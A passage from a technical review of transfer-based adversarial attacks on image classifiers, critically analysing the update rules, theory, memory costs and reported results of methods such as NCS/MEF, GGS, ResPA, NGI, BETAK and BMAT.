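| gₜ₋₂ − gₜ₋₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Shift under the original rule | −2.4 | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| Shift under the refined rule | −2.4 | −2.4 | +2.4 |

The rules disagree on two of the three pixels. If the gradient at the new neighbour is still (0.3, −0.4, 0.4) per level, the original rule lowers the loss by 2.64 and the refined rule raises it by 1.20. According to the latest gradient, the refined rule changes a pixel in the direction that lowers the loss only if the pixel's gradient entry has kept its sign and shrunk in magnitude, as in pixel 1. If the entry has grown in magnitude or changed sign, the change raises the loss.

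### The refined rule often climbs

At t = 0 there are no stored gradients, so neither rule shifts anything. At t = 1 there is only g₀, and the refined rule becomes

u′ = u − γ · sign(0 − g₀) = u + γ · sign(g₀).

Every pixel moves up the loss, which is the opposite of what an inner minimisation should do.

In the two-pixel example from the earlier attacks, the image is at (1, 1), inside the dip, and the stored gradient is (2, 2). With no random displacement and a shift of half a level, the original rule goes to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 2.0. This is the exact solution of the inner problem, and finding it took no new gradient. The refined rule goes to (1.5, 1.5), where the loss is 4.8, the same point NI-FGSM looked ahead to. The gradient happens to be (2, 2) at both points, so both rules move the image to (2, 2).

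The upward shift can also occur after t = 1, because under cross-entropy the gradient grows as the attack succeeds, and NCS stores gradients without normalising them. During this growth, gₜ₋₁ tends to be larger than gₜ₋₂ and to determine the sign of the difference. The refined rule then resembles PI-FGSM, which looks ahead along the previous gradient. Once the gradients stop growing, it is unclear whether the shift raises or lowers the loss. Swapping the two stored gradients reverses the shift, so if both predict the current gradient equally well, the shift is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it.

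The name "gradient inversion" therefore fits the original rule but not the refined one. If the refined rule does transfer better, it may be because it works as a look-ahead, or just because it spreads the neighbours in directions that affect the loss more than random ones do. A more accurate solution to the inner problem is probably not the reason. Testing a shift of the same length with random signs would help separate these explanations, as Wong and colleagues' comparison with random noise did for adversarial training.

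### What the shortcut costs in memory

According to the 2024 abstract, PGIA solves the inner problem "without any computation cost". It adds no backpropagations, and subtracting two stored arrays takes negligible time compared with a pass through the network. A one-step search with fresh gradients would have doubled the number of backpropagations to 400.

PGIA uses more memory than MI-FGSM. One gradient has 268,203 entries and takes up 1.07 MB at four bytes per entry. The refined rule stores two gradients for each of the 20 neighbours, which comes to about 43 MB per image, or 429 MB for a batch of ten. MI-FGSM stores one momentum array of 1.07 MB per image. A modern graphics processor can easily hold the extra data, but fewer images fit in a batch.

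Most of this storage is avoidable. The original rule uses only signs, which fit in one byte per entry, or 5.4 MB for all 20 neighbours. Since a stored gradient has no special connection to the neighbour it is assigned to, the attack could instead keep only the average gradient from each of the last two steps, which takes about 2 MB. All the neighbours would then shift in the same direction, which might help or hurt.

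### RAP and PGN as special cases

Qiu and colleagues also claim in two theorems that RAP and PGN are special cases of NCS. Both theorems need some correction to hold, and both concern the objectives rather than the attacks that approximate them.

According to the first theorem, NCS reduces to RAP when N = 1 and γ = ξ. With one neighbour the standard deviation is zero, so the score is the loss at that neighbour. But NCS searches around the random neighbour u₁, while RAP searches around the image z. If a pixel has the value 100 in z and both radii are 16, RAP considers values from 84 to 116. If the same pixel has the value 110 in u₁, NCS considers 94 to 126. The two ranges overlap by three-quarters on average, but the overlaps multiply across pixels, so the regions share about 6% of their volume on average with ten pixels and almost none with 268,203.

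The proof moves the centre of the search from u₁ to z without explanation. The reduction is correct if the sampling radius is zero, which makes u₁ equal to z, and γ equals RAP's radius. RAP is then NCS without random sampling. By default, NCS is close to the opposite extreme, since it samples over 32 levels and searches over 2.4.

The second theorem reduces NCS to PGN when ξ is small and γ = 0. With γ = 0 there is no shift, and for small ξ the earlier calculation gives σ ≈ ξ‖g‖₂/√3. The score becomes

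L ≈ J(z) − (λξ/√3)‖g‖₂,

which is the loss minus a penalty on the gradient, as in PGN. The published proof has an extra factor d in the variance, where d is the number of pixel values. One would get such a factor by replacing (g · r)² with its upper bound ‖g‖₂²‖r‖₂². For independent displacements the bound is far too high, because nearly all of a random r is perpendicular to g. Taken literally, the extra factor would make the penalty 518 times too strong. It does not change the form of the result, since λ can absorb any constant.

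The resemblance does not hold in practice. PGN samples within 48 levels and NCS within 32, neither of which is small. PGN enforces its penalty with a second gradient, whereas NCS with γ = 0 only reweights the neighbours by up to 0.3%, so it would behave like PGN without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues also remark that PGN needs the Hessian, which takes a lot of computation, but Ge and colleagues avoid computing it by using a finite difference.

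### A new objective in the 2025 revision

In August 2025 Qiu and colleagues revised the paper and renamed it *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*. The attack in it is called MEF. The standard deviation has gone, and the objective is now to

maximise over z in B(x, ε) the value of [ the minimum over c in B(z, 2ε) of the average of J over B(c, 0.15ε) ].

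An attack on this objective would search a wide region for the worst centre c and average the loss over a small region around it. The printed algorithm reverses this by drawing random points from the wide region, shifting each one by the small radius, and averaging the results, which is still the NCS approach.

The derivation also makes two assumptions that are hard to accept. One is that the loss at the worst centre, c, is about the same as at the image, although c can differ from the image by 32 levels in every pixel. The other is that no neighbour of c has a higher loss than c, but on any slope about half of them do.

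The revision motivates the objective by measuring how much the gradient changes direction between updates. On a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average cosine similarity of successive gradients was 0.10 for RAP and 0.25 for PGN, which it classes as worst-case methods, and 0.38 for FEM and 0.88 for TPA, which optimise average flatness. The revision interprets low similarity as a sign that the attack is jumping between unhelpful extremes and high similarity as a sign that it is settling too early. MEF is meant as a compromise. Success rates on Inception-v3 fit this interpretation, as the attacks with intermediate similarity, PGN (86.3%) and FEM (89.4%), did better than RAP (70.2%) and TPA (60.5%). But these are only four attacks, and they differ in many other ways.

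### The revised theory of flatness

The theoretical part is new too. It replaces the two reductions with a bound on the gap between the target's loss J′ and the surrogate's loss J at the adversarial image. For a perturbation δ of the clean image x, the bound is a sum over n = 0, 1, 2, … of

(‖δ‖ⁿ/n!) × [ surrogate unevenness + target unevenness + discrepancy between the models ].

For n = 0, unevenness is the average difference between the loss at x and the loss at random points around it, and the discrepancy is the average difference between the two models' losses at those points. For higher n, the nth derivatives replace the losses.

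The bound has a basic flaw as an argument for flat maxima, because it measures all three quantities around the clean image, where the attack cannot change how uneven the loss is. The perturbation enters only through its size, so the bound is the same for flat and sharp adversarial images with perturbations of equal size.

Starting from the adversarial image z avoids this. For any neighbour u,

J′(z) − J(z) = [ J′(z) − J′(u) ] + [ J′(u) − J(u) ] + [ J(u) − J(z) ].

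Taking absolute values and averaging over u shows that the gap is at most the target's unevenness around z, plus the average discrepancy between the models, plus the surrogate's unevenness around z. An attack can directly reduce only the last term, by finding a flatter place on the surrogate. The bounds for AFA and for diverse surrogates have the same limitation.

The revision goes further and concludes that surrogate flatness is "both necessary and sufficient" for better transfer in practice. An upper bound cannot show that flatness is necessary, because the gap may be small even when the bound is large. The bound also doesn't show that the n = 0 term dominates. The revision argues that higher terms fade quickly because ‖δ‖ is much smaller than 1, which is true if ‖δ‖ is the largest change to a single pixel, 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the Euclidean length of a perturbation that uses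 the whole budget is about 32, and ‖δ‖ⁿ/n! then grows until n is about 32. Using the per-pixel measure doesn't fix this, because the derivatives must then be measured by sums over all pixels, which are correspondingly large.

This theory is part of a dispute over whether flatter adversarial images transfer better. Fan, Li and colleagues, who developed the TPA attack, had questioned the prevailing belief that they do in *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024). The revision argues that their conclusion is wrong because their analysis considered only first-order flatness.

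The revision's own measurements give them some support. It estimated how uneven the ResNet-50 loss was around the images from eleven attacks, using 128 random points within 32 levels of each image. TPA reached a flatter region than PGN (2.71 against 2.93) but succeeded far less often on Inception-v3. FEM's region was much less flat, at 12.20, yet FEM succeeded slightly more often than PGN. Across all eleven attacks, the rank correlation between unevenness and success on Inception-v3 is about −0.63. Without TPA it is −0.87, close to the −0.92 from the paper's other ranking of attacks on the same surrogate. Flatness is clearly associated with transfer in these data but does not guarantee it, as TPA shows.

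### What changed in the algorithm

The revised shift uses all earlier gradients instead of two. In the table, ĝ is a gradient divided by the sum of its absolute values. The revision swaps the symbols γ and ξ, but the table uses the 2024 notation, where γ is the length of the shift.

| | NCS (2024) | MEF (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of each neighbour | +γ · sign(gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂) | +γ · sign(ĝₜ₋₁ − 0.9ĝₜ₋₂ + 0.81ĝₜ₋₃ − …) |
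| Stored for each neighbour between steps | Two gradients | One running sum |
| Stored per image | 43 MB | 21 MB |
| Averaging | Average first, then normalise | Normalise each gradient, then average |
| Decay of the outer momentum | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Outer steps | 10 | 10 or 20 |

The NCS rule is the same as in its earlier form, but with the minus sign moved inside the brackets. Written this way, it matches the start of the MEF rule except for the normalisation and the factor 0.9. MEF also shifts upward at t = 1, because its running sum then contains only ĝ₀ with a plus sign, so the upward shift in NCS is unlikely to be a misprint.

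MEF may shift pixels up the loss even more consistently than NCS. If a pixel's normalised gradient stays constant, the terms in brackets add up to 1.00, 0.10, 0.91, 0.18 and 0.84 times that gradient at steps 1 to 5. The total never becomes negative, so the pixel always shifts up the loss. A pixel shifts down only if its gradient shrinks enough or changes sign at the right moment.

The revision's text does not explain this. It presents the step as a way to approximate a minimisation with little computation, and the exact search it describes does subtract the sign of the gradient. Qiu and colleagues describe the alternating sum as momentum that stabilises the direction. But ordinary momentum adds past gradients, whereas this rule subtracts every second one, which emphasises changes in the gradient. They nevertheless found that setting the inner decay factor to 0.9 raised the success rate by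 about 10%, while tuning the outer momentum made little difference.

### From a good approximation to a deliberately weak one

The 2024 paper recommends PGIA because it approximates the inner solution well. The revision gives nearly the opposite reason. It argues that an accurate inner search makes the problem unbalanced, because each of the 20 neighbours can move freely to a weak point, while the outer step must raise the loss at all of them by moving a single image. Reusing old gradients is meant to weaken the inner search, and the revision calls this gradient balancing optimization.

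The evidence is a test on 100 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. With one to four fresh gradients per inner search, the attack reached success rates of 84% to 90% after 100 outer steps. With reused gradients, it reached 90% to 98% within ten outer steps. Using more fresh gradients per search slowed the attack and lowered its final success rate.

This appears to contradict Qin and colleagues, who found that more inner steps improved RAP, but the two experiments set the step length differently. Qin and colleagues kept the radius fixed and shortened the steps as they added more, which made the search finer. In the search printed in the revision, every step is as long as the small search radius, so the first step already moves nearly every pixel to the edge. A later step can only leave a pixel there or send it back towards the middle, so extra steps of that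 length add little precision.

The comparison may also confuse the direction of the shift with its accuracy. The fresh-gradient search moves down the loss, while the reused-gradient rule, as printed, often moves up. If the experiments used the rules as printed, they tested both direction and accuracy. A fair test of accuracy would compare fresh and stale gradients with the same sign and step length.

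On normally trained targets, MEF with ten steps had an average success rate 1.8 percentage points higher than PGN's while using half as many gradients. With 20 steps, it used the same number of gradients as PGN and averaged 6.7 points higher. For transfer from Inception-v3 to its hardened version, Qiu and colleagues reported a success rate of 71.1% in 2024, while the revision reports 65.1% for MEF with the same ten steps and 69.0% with 20. Different pretrained weights could account for the drop, so these figures don't show whether the changes improved on the 2024 attack.

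### A similar saving in network training

Momentum-SAM, a training method from 2024, aims at the same kind of saving for sharpness-aware minimisation. SAM uses the first of its two gradients only to choose the direction in which to shift the weights. An optimiser with momentum already stores a decaying sum m of past gradients, so it could shift the weights along that sum instead. If m points up the loss, as the gradient does, the shift would be

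ê = ρm/‖m‖₂,

and each update would need one new gradient instead of two.

This would take no extra memory for stored gradients, because training with momentum already stores m. NCS could similarly shift all its neighbours against the outer momentum. Its 43 MB comes from giving each neighbour its own direction.

In training, SAM measures its first gradient on the current minibatch, whereas m combines gradients from many minibatches. The sum is probably a better guide to the loss on the whole training set and a worse one to the loss on the current minibatch. Whether that matters depends on which of the two losses SAM has to flatten to help. An attack has no minibatches and its surrogate never changes, so its stored gradients are out of date only because the image has moved and the attack has drawn new neighbours.

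Another way to combine the two ideas is to use them at different times. *FedWMSAM* (Li) does this for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. It uses the cosine similarity between directions to decide how to combine momentum and SAM, so it relies on momentum early in training and on SAM later. RAP-LS similarly runs the plain attack first and the inner search afterwards, but it switches at a fixed step. NCS and MEF start shifting their neighbours at the second step, when they have only one old gradient to use.

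## Other uses of past gradients and shortened inner loops, 2024 to 2026

PGIA is designed to lower the loss before computing each gradient. Gradient-guided sampling (GGS), which appeared at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, also reuses old gradients without extra computation, but uses them to raise the loss.

### Sampling up the loss

At each of its ten steps, GGS computes gradients at 20 neighbours of the current image z, one after another. It places neighbour i at

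uᵢ = z + |pᵢ| · sign(gᵢ₋₁),

where gᵢ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous neighbour and |pᵢ| holds a random distance for each pixel, between 0 and 32 levels. The first neighbour has no predecessor, so it uses a random direction. GGS then averages the 20 gradients and updates the momentum and the image as MI-FGSM does.

GGS needs only the previous gradient to place the next neighbour, and storing it takes 1.07 MB per image. This gradient is more recent than the one PGIA uses because it comes from the same outer step, so the image has not moved since, although the sampling point has. The shift is also much larger. PGIA adds 2.4 levels to a random displacement, whereas GGS moves an average pixel 16 levels, and only the distance is random. If the previous gradient predicts the signs well, the loss at these neighbours is far higher than at the image.

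*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* justifies looking ahead along a recent gradient by a trade-off between attack strength, which it calls exploitation, and flatness, which it associates with exploration. Momentum attacks reach high but narrow maxima of the loss. Averaging over random neighbours leads to flatter regions with lower loss, because the sampled gradients point in different directions. Looking ahead should align them better and make up some of the difference in loss.

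Targeted attacks on the surrogate give the clearest evidence of lost strength. On a ResNet-50 surrogate, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label for 98.1% of images, PGN for 49.5% and GGS for 90.7%. GGS thus recovered most of the strength that PGN lost, and its attacks also transferred better to other models. On DenseNet-121, for example, targeted success was 0.2% for MI-FGSM, 4.7% for PGN and 28.6% for GGS.

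### What the direction test leaves out

The paper compares three ways of choosing the direction, with the same random distances. The images come from a ResNet-50, and the last column averages eight target models:

| Direction of each neighbour | Surrogate | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3 | 63.7 |
| Sum of the gradients so far in this step | 97.5 | 58.8 |
| Previous gradient (GGS) | 99.3 | 79.9 |

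Guiding the sampling with the sum of past gradients did worse than no guidance. The paper attributes this to the first few gradients, which are unreliable but influence every later neighbour. To see how this could happen, suppose the loss peaks 5 levels above a pixel's current value and falls on both sides. A neighbour 16 levels up has a negative gradient, so GGS places the next one below the current value, where the gradient is positive, and the one after that above it again. The gradients roughly cancel, as they do with random sampling, so the pixel has little influence on the average. A sum changes sign only after enough opposing gradients have accumulated, so later neighbours can stay on one side for a long time.

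The test shows that the previous gradient is a useful guide, but it can't show that going up the loss is better than going down, because none of the three versions steps down. Reversing the sign of the shift would have tested this with no extra computation.

The 16-point gain over random sampling may also be inflated by a weak baseline. PGN averaged 73.8% on the same eight targets, ten points above random sampling, but *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* found smaller gaps with a different surrogate. Here PGN sampled within 48 levels and random sampling within 32, which could explain part of the difference.

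Against PGN itself, GGS did better with half as many gradients. The table averages five normally trained targets and three hardened ones:

| Surrogate | Normally trained: PGN | Normally trained: GGS | Hardened: PGN | Hardened: GGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.5 | 82.6 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 68.0 |
| ViT-B | 76.8 | 86.6 | 64.8 | 72.3 |

The advantage was smaller on hardened models for all three surrogates. When DiffPure cleaned the images first, GGS did worse than PGN (42.1% against 47.0%). The earlier look-ahead attacks showed a similar pattern.

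The GGS paper also compares GGS with NCS, which uses the same 200 gradients, over ten random runs on six normally trained models. GGS averaged 85.1% from ResNet-50 and 88.7% from ViT-B, compared with 76.4% and 81.7% for NCS. The two were nearly even from Inception-v3, at 69.6% for GGS and 70.4% for NCS. This comparison does not settle the question of direction either, because NCS often moves up the loss too.

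Adding GGS to PGN raised PGN's nine-model average from 76.5% to 83.2%. But GGS alone reached 82.1%, so PGN's second gradient doubled the computation and added only about one percentage point.

On ResNet-50, GGS processed 4.9 images per second, compared with 2.5 for PGN, 4.7 for variance tuning and 43.5 for MI-FGSM. Because each neighbour depends on the one before, GGS cannot compute its 20 gradients for an image in parallel. This hardly matters in this test, which processed 64 images at a time, but for a single image, a parallel version of random sampling could be much faster than GGS.

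### Subtracting a running average

Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, object to the usual downhill step for a different reason. If the loss drops very sharply somewhere within the search radius, the steepest direction leads there, and raising the loss at that spot may raise it little in the rest of the neighbourhood. Their attack, ResPA, mixes two gradients per random neighbour, as PGN does, but uses past gradients to choose where to take the second one.

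ResPA keeps a running average e, which starts at zero. After each step it replaces e with θe + (1 − θ)ḡ, where ḡ is the average mixed gradient of that step and θ is 0.6. At the next step it

1. computes the gradient g at the current image,
2. forms a reference gradient M = θe + (1 − θ)g,
3. takes the residual r = g − M,
4. places the second point for each neighbour u at u − ρr/‖r‖, where ρ is the search radius.

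Substituting M into the residual gives

r = g − θe − (1 − θ)g = θ(g − e).

ResPA divides by the length of r, which cancels the factor θ. The attack therefore moves against the difference between the current gradient and the running average, and the reference gradient is an unnecessary intermediate step.

For a pixel whose gradient g stays at 0.5, the running average e is 0, 0.2, 0.32 and 0.39 at the first four steps. The difference g − e shrinks but stays positive, so ResPA keeps moving the pixel down the loss. If the gradient then drops to 0.1, the difference becomes negative and ResPA moves the pixel up the loss.

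Subtracting the running average from the current gradient appears to give sudden changes more influence on the direction, although Peng and colleagues say that the residual suppresses the current gradient when it fluctuates. If the running average is 0.5 and the gradient jumps to 0.9, the subtraction removes the steady 0.5 and leaves the jump of 0.4.

In the paper's tests, ResPA uses five neighbours. Each step takes one gradient at the image and two per neighbour, which makes 110 gradients per image, compared with 100 for PGN with five neighbours. All neighbours share the same residual, so ResPA can compute the other ten gradients of a step in parallel, while PGN must compute the first gradient at each neighbour before it can place the second point. Apart from the usual momentum, ResPA stores only one running average between steps.

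ResPA's gains over PGN were small. The average success rate over eight models, including the surrogate, rose from 63.6% to 64.6% with Inception-v3, from 84.2% to 84.6% with ResNet-50, and from 87.2% to 87.5% with DenseNet-121. Peng and colleagues report that θ has little influence between 0.2 and 1. As θ approaches 1, the running average hardly moves from zero, and ResPA becomes an ordinary step down the current gradient. This suggests that subtracting the running average contributes little.

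### Gradients from near the clean image

Guo and colleagues based their attack, NGI, on their observation that early gradients transfer best. NGI collects more of these gradients without adding steps by running five steps, then resetting the image to the clean photograph while keeping the momentum. The remaining five steps must then be twice as long to use the whole budget. Doubling the step size on its own lowered success on hardened models by 5.2 to 9.3 points, so NGI splits each long step between two branches. One branch uses the ordinary image, and the other uses a copy in which each pixel has a 10% chance of being set to zero. Each branch has its own momentum, and the image moves by the sum of the two sign steps.

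NGI raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 45.2% to 61.6% when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, and from 13.5% to 20.0% on a hardened Inception-v3. It computes 20 gradients per image instead of 10, so Guo and colleagues' claim that it adds no time holds only if the processor can run both branches in parallel. In a test with input transformations, returning to the clean image raised the average success rate over seven models only from 72.8% to 74.7%, while the complete method reached 81.7%, so much of the benefit seems to depend on the masked branch.

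"Near the clean image" is also imprecise, because the printed algorithm uses both branches from the start. A pixel can therefore move 3.2 levels per step and reach the edge of the budget before the attack returns to the clean image.

Two attacks from 2026 change the choice of points. The Path Flatness Attack (Tao, Peng and Wang, AAAI 2026) penalises low-loss points along the path to the weakest neighbour. Local Perturbation Augmentation (CVPR 2026) replaces the random neighbours.

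### Up, down or neither

The rules that shift a point using past gradients can be compared on a single pixel whose gradient is positive, so that increasing its value raises the loss:

| Rule | Gradient steady | Gradient growing | Gradient shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGIA, original | Down the loss | Down | Down |
| PGIA, refined | No shift | Up | Down |
| GGS | Up | Up | Up |
| ResPA | Down | Down | Down at first, later up |
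| NGI | No shift | No shift | No shift |

ResPA and the refined version of PGIA respond to changes in the gradient with opposite signs. When the gradient grows, PGIA moves with the change and ResPA moves against it.

The results don't consistently favour one direction. GGS always moves toward higher loss and clearly beat PGN, which adds a gradient from a point in the direction of lower loss. But in the tests of AFA, taking the extra gradients toward lower loss worked better than taking them toward higher loss. Distance may explain the conflict, since GGS moves an average pixel 16 levels and AFA's finite differences are much shorter. Another possible reason is that GGS replaces the random directions, while AFA adds points around neighbours that are still random. Varying direction and distance separately could test these explanations.

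### An inner problem that contains a whole attack

Bilevel attacks have a different kind of inner problem, which is the attack itself. The outer problem chooses where the attack starts. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such attack, BETAK. It judges a starting point by how well the finished image fools additional models, which the paper calls "pseudo-victims". The attack uses these models' gradients, so they are also surrogates.

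Write s for the starting image and zₖ for the image after k inner steps. Let Q be the average loss of the additional models. BETAK tries to

maximise Q(z at the last inner step) over s in B(x, ε), where z₀ = s and zₖ₊₁ = Π[ zₖ + α∇J(zₖ) ].

The inner steps use the gradient itself instead of its sign. Almost any small change leaves the sign the same, so its derivative is zero and differentiating through it would give no information about how to improve s in the outer problem.

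To improve the starting image, the attack needs the hypergradient. This is the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the outer variable, including the effect of that variable on the inner result. Ignoring the projection, moving zₖ by a small amount η moves zₖ₊₁ by η + αHₖη, where Hₖ is the Hessian of the surrogate's loss at zₖ. For three inner steps, the chain rule gives

hypergradient = (I + αH₀)(I + αH₁)(I + αH₂) ∇Q(z₃),

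where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The calculation runs from right to left. It starts with the additional models' gradient at the final image and carries it back through the inner steps one at a time. Automatic differentiation does this without building any Hessian, but it has to keep the intermediate results of every inner step in memory.

For example, if the surrogate's loss has curvature −0.5 at a single pixel and α is 0.4, each factor is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Moving the start by one level then moves the end of a three-step attack by 0.8³, or about 0.51 levels. If the additional models' gradient at the end is 2, the hypergradient is 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02.

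BETAK moves the starting image by the sign of the hypergradient and repeats the process. The untargeted tests use ten outer updates with ten inner steps each, then run an ordinary attack from the improved starting image. They allow a perturbation of 8/255, half the usual budget.

Because the update uses only signs, computing the exact hypergradient may be unnecessary. If the surrogate's curvature is small, every factor is close to I and the hypergradient is close to ∇Q at the final image, which takes only one ordinary gradient computation. Sharpness-aware minimisation makes a similar simplification when it treats its inner step as a constant. Liu and colleagues do not test replacing the hypergradient with ∇Q at the final image.

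### Truncating the inner run

BETAK computes Q after every inner step and calculates the hypergradient from the weakest point, where Q is lowest, instead of always backpropagating through all the steps. If the values of Q after the five inner steps are 0.9, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.5, the attack uses the image after the second step and backpropagates through two steps instead of five. It still runs all five steps forward and has to evaluate the additional models after each one.

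This search resembles the worst-neighbour search in RAP, but covers only images along the attack's own path. The outer update then improves the weakest of these images. Liu and colleagues take the rule from work on bilevel problems with non-convex inner objectives, where more inner steps do not necessarily bring the outer objective closer to its best value.

With ten inner steps, truncation had no significant effect on success. With 20, the untruncated version did worse on some targets than it had with ten, and the truncated version did best. Backpropagating through 20 steps with truncation also took less time than backpropagating through ten without it.

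Liu and colleagues added BETAK to BPA, a method that modifies the surrogate network. Averaged over seven targets not used to generate the attack, the success rate rose from 38.4% to 45.0% with PGD, but only from 54.0% to 55.3% with the stronger VMI-FGSM. The abstract's "53.41% increase" is a relative figure for one hardened model, against which the success rate rose from 18.2% to 27.9%.

The comparison favours BETAK because BETAK uses gradients from ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, while the competing attacks use gradients from ResNet-50 only. An attack that averaged the gradients of all three networks would be a fairer baseline. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the bilevel method and how much from the extra models.

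### Adapting the surrogate inside the attack

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, let the surrogate fight back. Their attack, BMAT, also learns a starting image, but its inner problem changes the surrogate's weights ω along with the image:

maximise over z the value of [ the minimum over ω of J(z; ω) + τJ(x; ω) ].

BMAT optimises the image to fool the surrogate while adjusting the surrogate's weights to classify that image correctly. The second term, with weight τ, keeps the surrogate accurate on the clean photograph. RAP searches for a nearby image on which the attack is weak, while BMAT searches for a nearby version of the model on which it is weak. Searching over models is closer to what transfer requires, although a slightly adjusted ResNet-50 may still have little in common with a transformer.

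BMAT does not solve the inner problem exactly. It takes five or ten joint steps, and at each one

1. a single backpropagation computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights,
2. the image moves up the surrogate's loss,
3. the weights move down the combined loss.

Free adversarial training saves computation in the same way. The weights and the image are optimised against each other only briefly. The weights never reach their best response to any particular image, so the result depends on the step sizes and the number of steps. BMAT restores the original weights for each new batch of images. By default, it also uses the original surrogate for the final ten-step attack.

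To update the starting image, BMAT aims to avoid BETAK's backpropagation through the inner steps. Write f for the inner objective and F for the outer one. The paper's formula is

hypergradient ≈ Cᵀh, where h solves Bh = ∇F.

B contains the second derivatives of f with respect to the image, and C contains the mixed derivatives with respect to the image and the starting point. The conjugate gradient method approximates h using repeated products with B, without building B itself.

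This approach normally relies on the outer variable appearing in the inner objective, but f does not contain the starting image, which only determines where the inner steps begin. Strictly, C is therefore zero and so is the hypergradient. One can make C non-zero by treating the final image as a function of the start. If D describes how the final image moves with the start, then C = BD, and

Cᵀh = DᵀBh = Dᵀ∇F.

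This is the same hypergradient as in BETAK, and computing D exactly requires backpropagating through the inner steps. If the program sets D to the identity, the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient of F at the final image, and there is no need to solve for h. The formulas alone do not show which version produced the results.

### What the bilevel attacks cost

Liu, Guo and Gao compare several attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate, averaging success over ten targets:

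| Attack | Backward passes | Average success (%) | Memory (GB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| PGD | 40 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| RAP | 400 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| BETAK | 40 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 6.4 |
| BMAT | 40 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

BMAT did best and needed about a third of BETAK's memory. But the work behind the 40 backward passes differs between methods. BMAT's three outer updates of ten joint steps each, plus ten final steps, already total 40 without counting the second model's gradients or the search for h. PGD's 30 extra passes took about half a second, while BETAK took 3.2 seconds longer than PGD for the same nominal 40 passes.

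The success rates in this table are also lower than in the paper's main results, where PGD averaged 13.4% on the ten targets with ten steps and 13.7% with 40. BMAT reached 18.6%, so extra steps alone do not explain its gain. The main experiments use Inception-v3 as a second model, which gives BMAT the same advantage that BETAK has.

Another version replaces the second architecture with random variations of the ResNet-50's own weights. It raised PGD's average success rate across ten targets from 13.4% to 18.9%. Nearly half of that gain came from MobileNet, where success rose from 36.6% to 63.2%. The average for the other nine targets rose from 10.8% to 14.0%.

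Only one test isolates the effect of changing the weights, and it uses segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Adding weight adaptation to the learned start made the attack slightly weaker on convolutional targets and slightly stronger on transformers. This fits the idea that changing the surrogate matters most when the target's architecture is very different from the surrogate's, but the evidence comes from only two surrogates and two transformer targets.

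With images processed one at a time, a momentum attack with random resizing took 0.35 seconds, used 399 MB of memory and had an average success rate of 39.5%. The default BMAT without a second architecture took 1.49 seconds, used 1,201 MB and raised the average to 46.5%. Also adapting the weights during the final attack increased it to 49.3%, with a time of 1.62 seconds and memory use of 1,290 MB.

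## How approximation error affects transfer

An exact inner search would find the lowest loss near each random neighbour. PGIA instead moves the neighbour once, by the sign of a stored gradient, which can go wrong in four ways:

- The gradient is stale, because the image has moved since the attack computed it.
- It comes from a different random neighbour.
- The attack keeps only its sign.
- A single step replaces the search.

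The usual way to bound such errors is to assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate L, so that for any two points a and b

‖∇J(a) − ∇J(b)‖₂ ≤ L‖a − b‖₂.

The gradients of Inception and ResNet surrogates jump whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L holds everywhere. But if L is a typical rate of change, the inequality still shows which errors can be large.

### The distance between old and new neighbours

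NCS draws new neighbours at every step from within ξ = 2ε of the image. The difference between an old neighbour and a new one therefore has a standard deviation of ξ√(2/3), or about 1.6ε (26 levels), in each pixel value. The image moves far less, so using an older gradient adds very little to the distance between neighbours.

The inner shift is only 0.15ε, or 2.4 levels, while the stored gradient comes from a point about eleven times that far away. Smoothness cannot justify reusing it. If L were small enough to guarantee that the stored gradient is off by at most half the length of the true one, it would also guarantee that the shift changes the gradient by less than 5% of its length. Shifting the neighbour would then hardly affect the outer step, and the attack might as well omit it.

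If the reuse works, it must be because gradients across the whole neighbourhood share a component. Suppose each gradient is this shared component plus independent noise, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The average of 20 stored gradients would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.26 to a new one, because averaging removes most of the noise. NCS would therefore predict new gradients better if it used this average for every neighbour instead of each neighbour's own stored gradient.

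### From a wrong gradient to a wrong shift

In the linear approximation, a shift of −γ · sign(g), where g is the true gradient at a neighbour, lowers the loss by γ‖g‖₁. Using the stored gradient h instead lowers the loss by 2γ|gᵢ| less for each entry hᵢ with the wrong sign. An entry can only have the wrong sign if it differs from gᵢ by at least |gᵢ|, so the total shortfall is at most 2γ‖g − h‖₁.

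For example, if g is (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) and h is (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), only the second sign of h is wrong. With γ at 2.4 levels, the true signs from g lower the loss by 2.16, and the stored signs from h lower it by 1.68. Errors tend to reverse the signs of small entries, which affect the loss least.

Keeping only the sign of each gradient component introduces no error by itself when the loss is linear, but it discards the magnitudes, which could indicate which signs are reliable.

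Combining the shortfall with the smoothness assumption gives an upper bound on how much each error can raise the loss above the lowest value within reach. Here n is the number of pixel values, and the last column leaves out the common factor Ln:

| Source of error | Upper bound | At NCS's settings |
|---|---|---|
| One step instead of an exact search | Lnγ² | 5.8 |
| The image has moved by up to 1.6 levels | 2Lnγ × 1.6 | 7.7 |
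| The new neighbour is typically 26 levels away | 2Lnγ × 26 | 125 |

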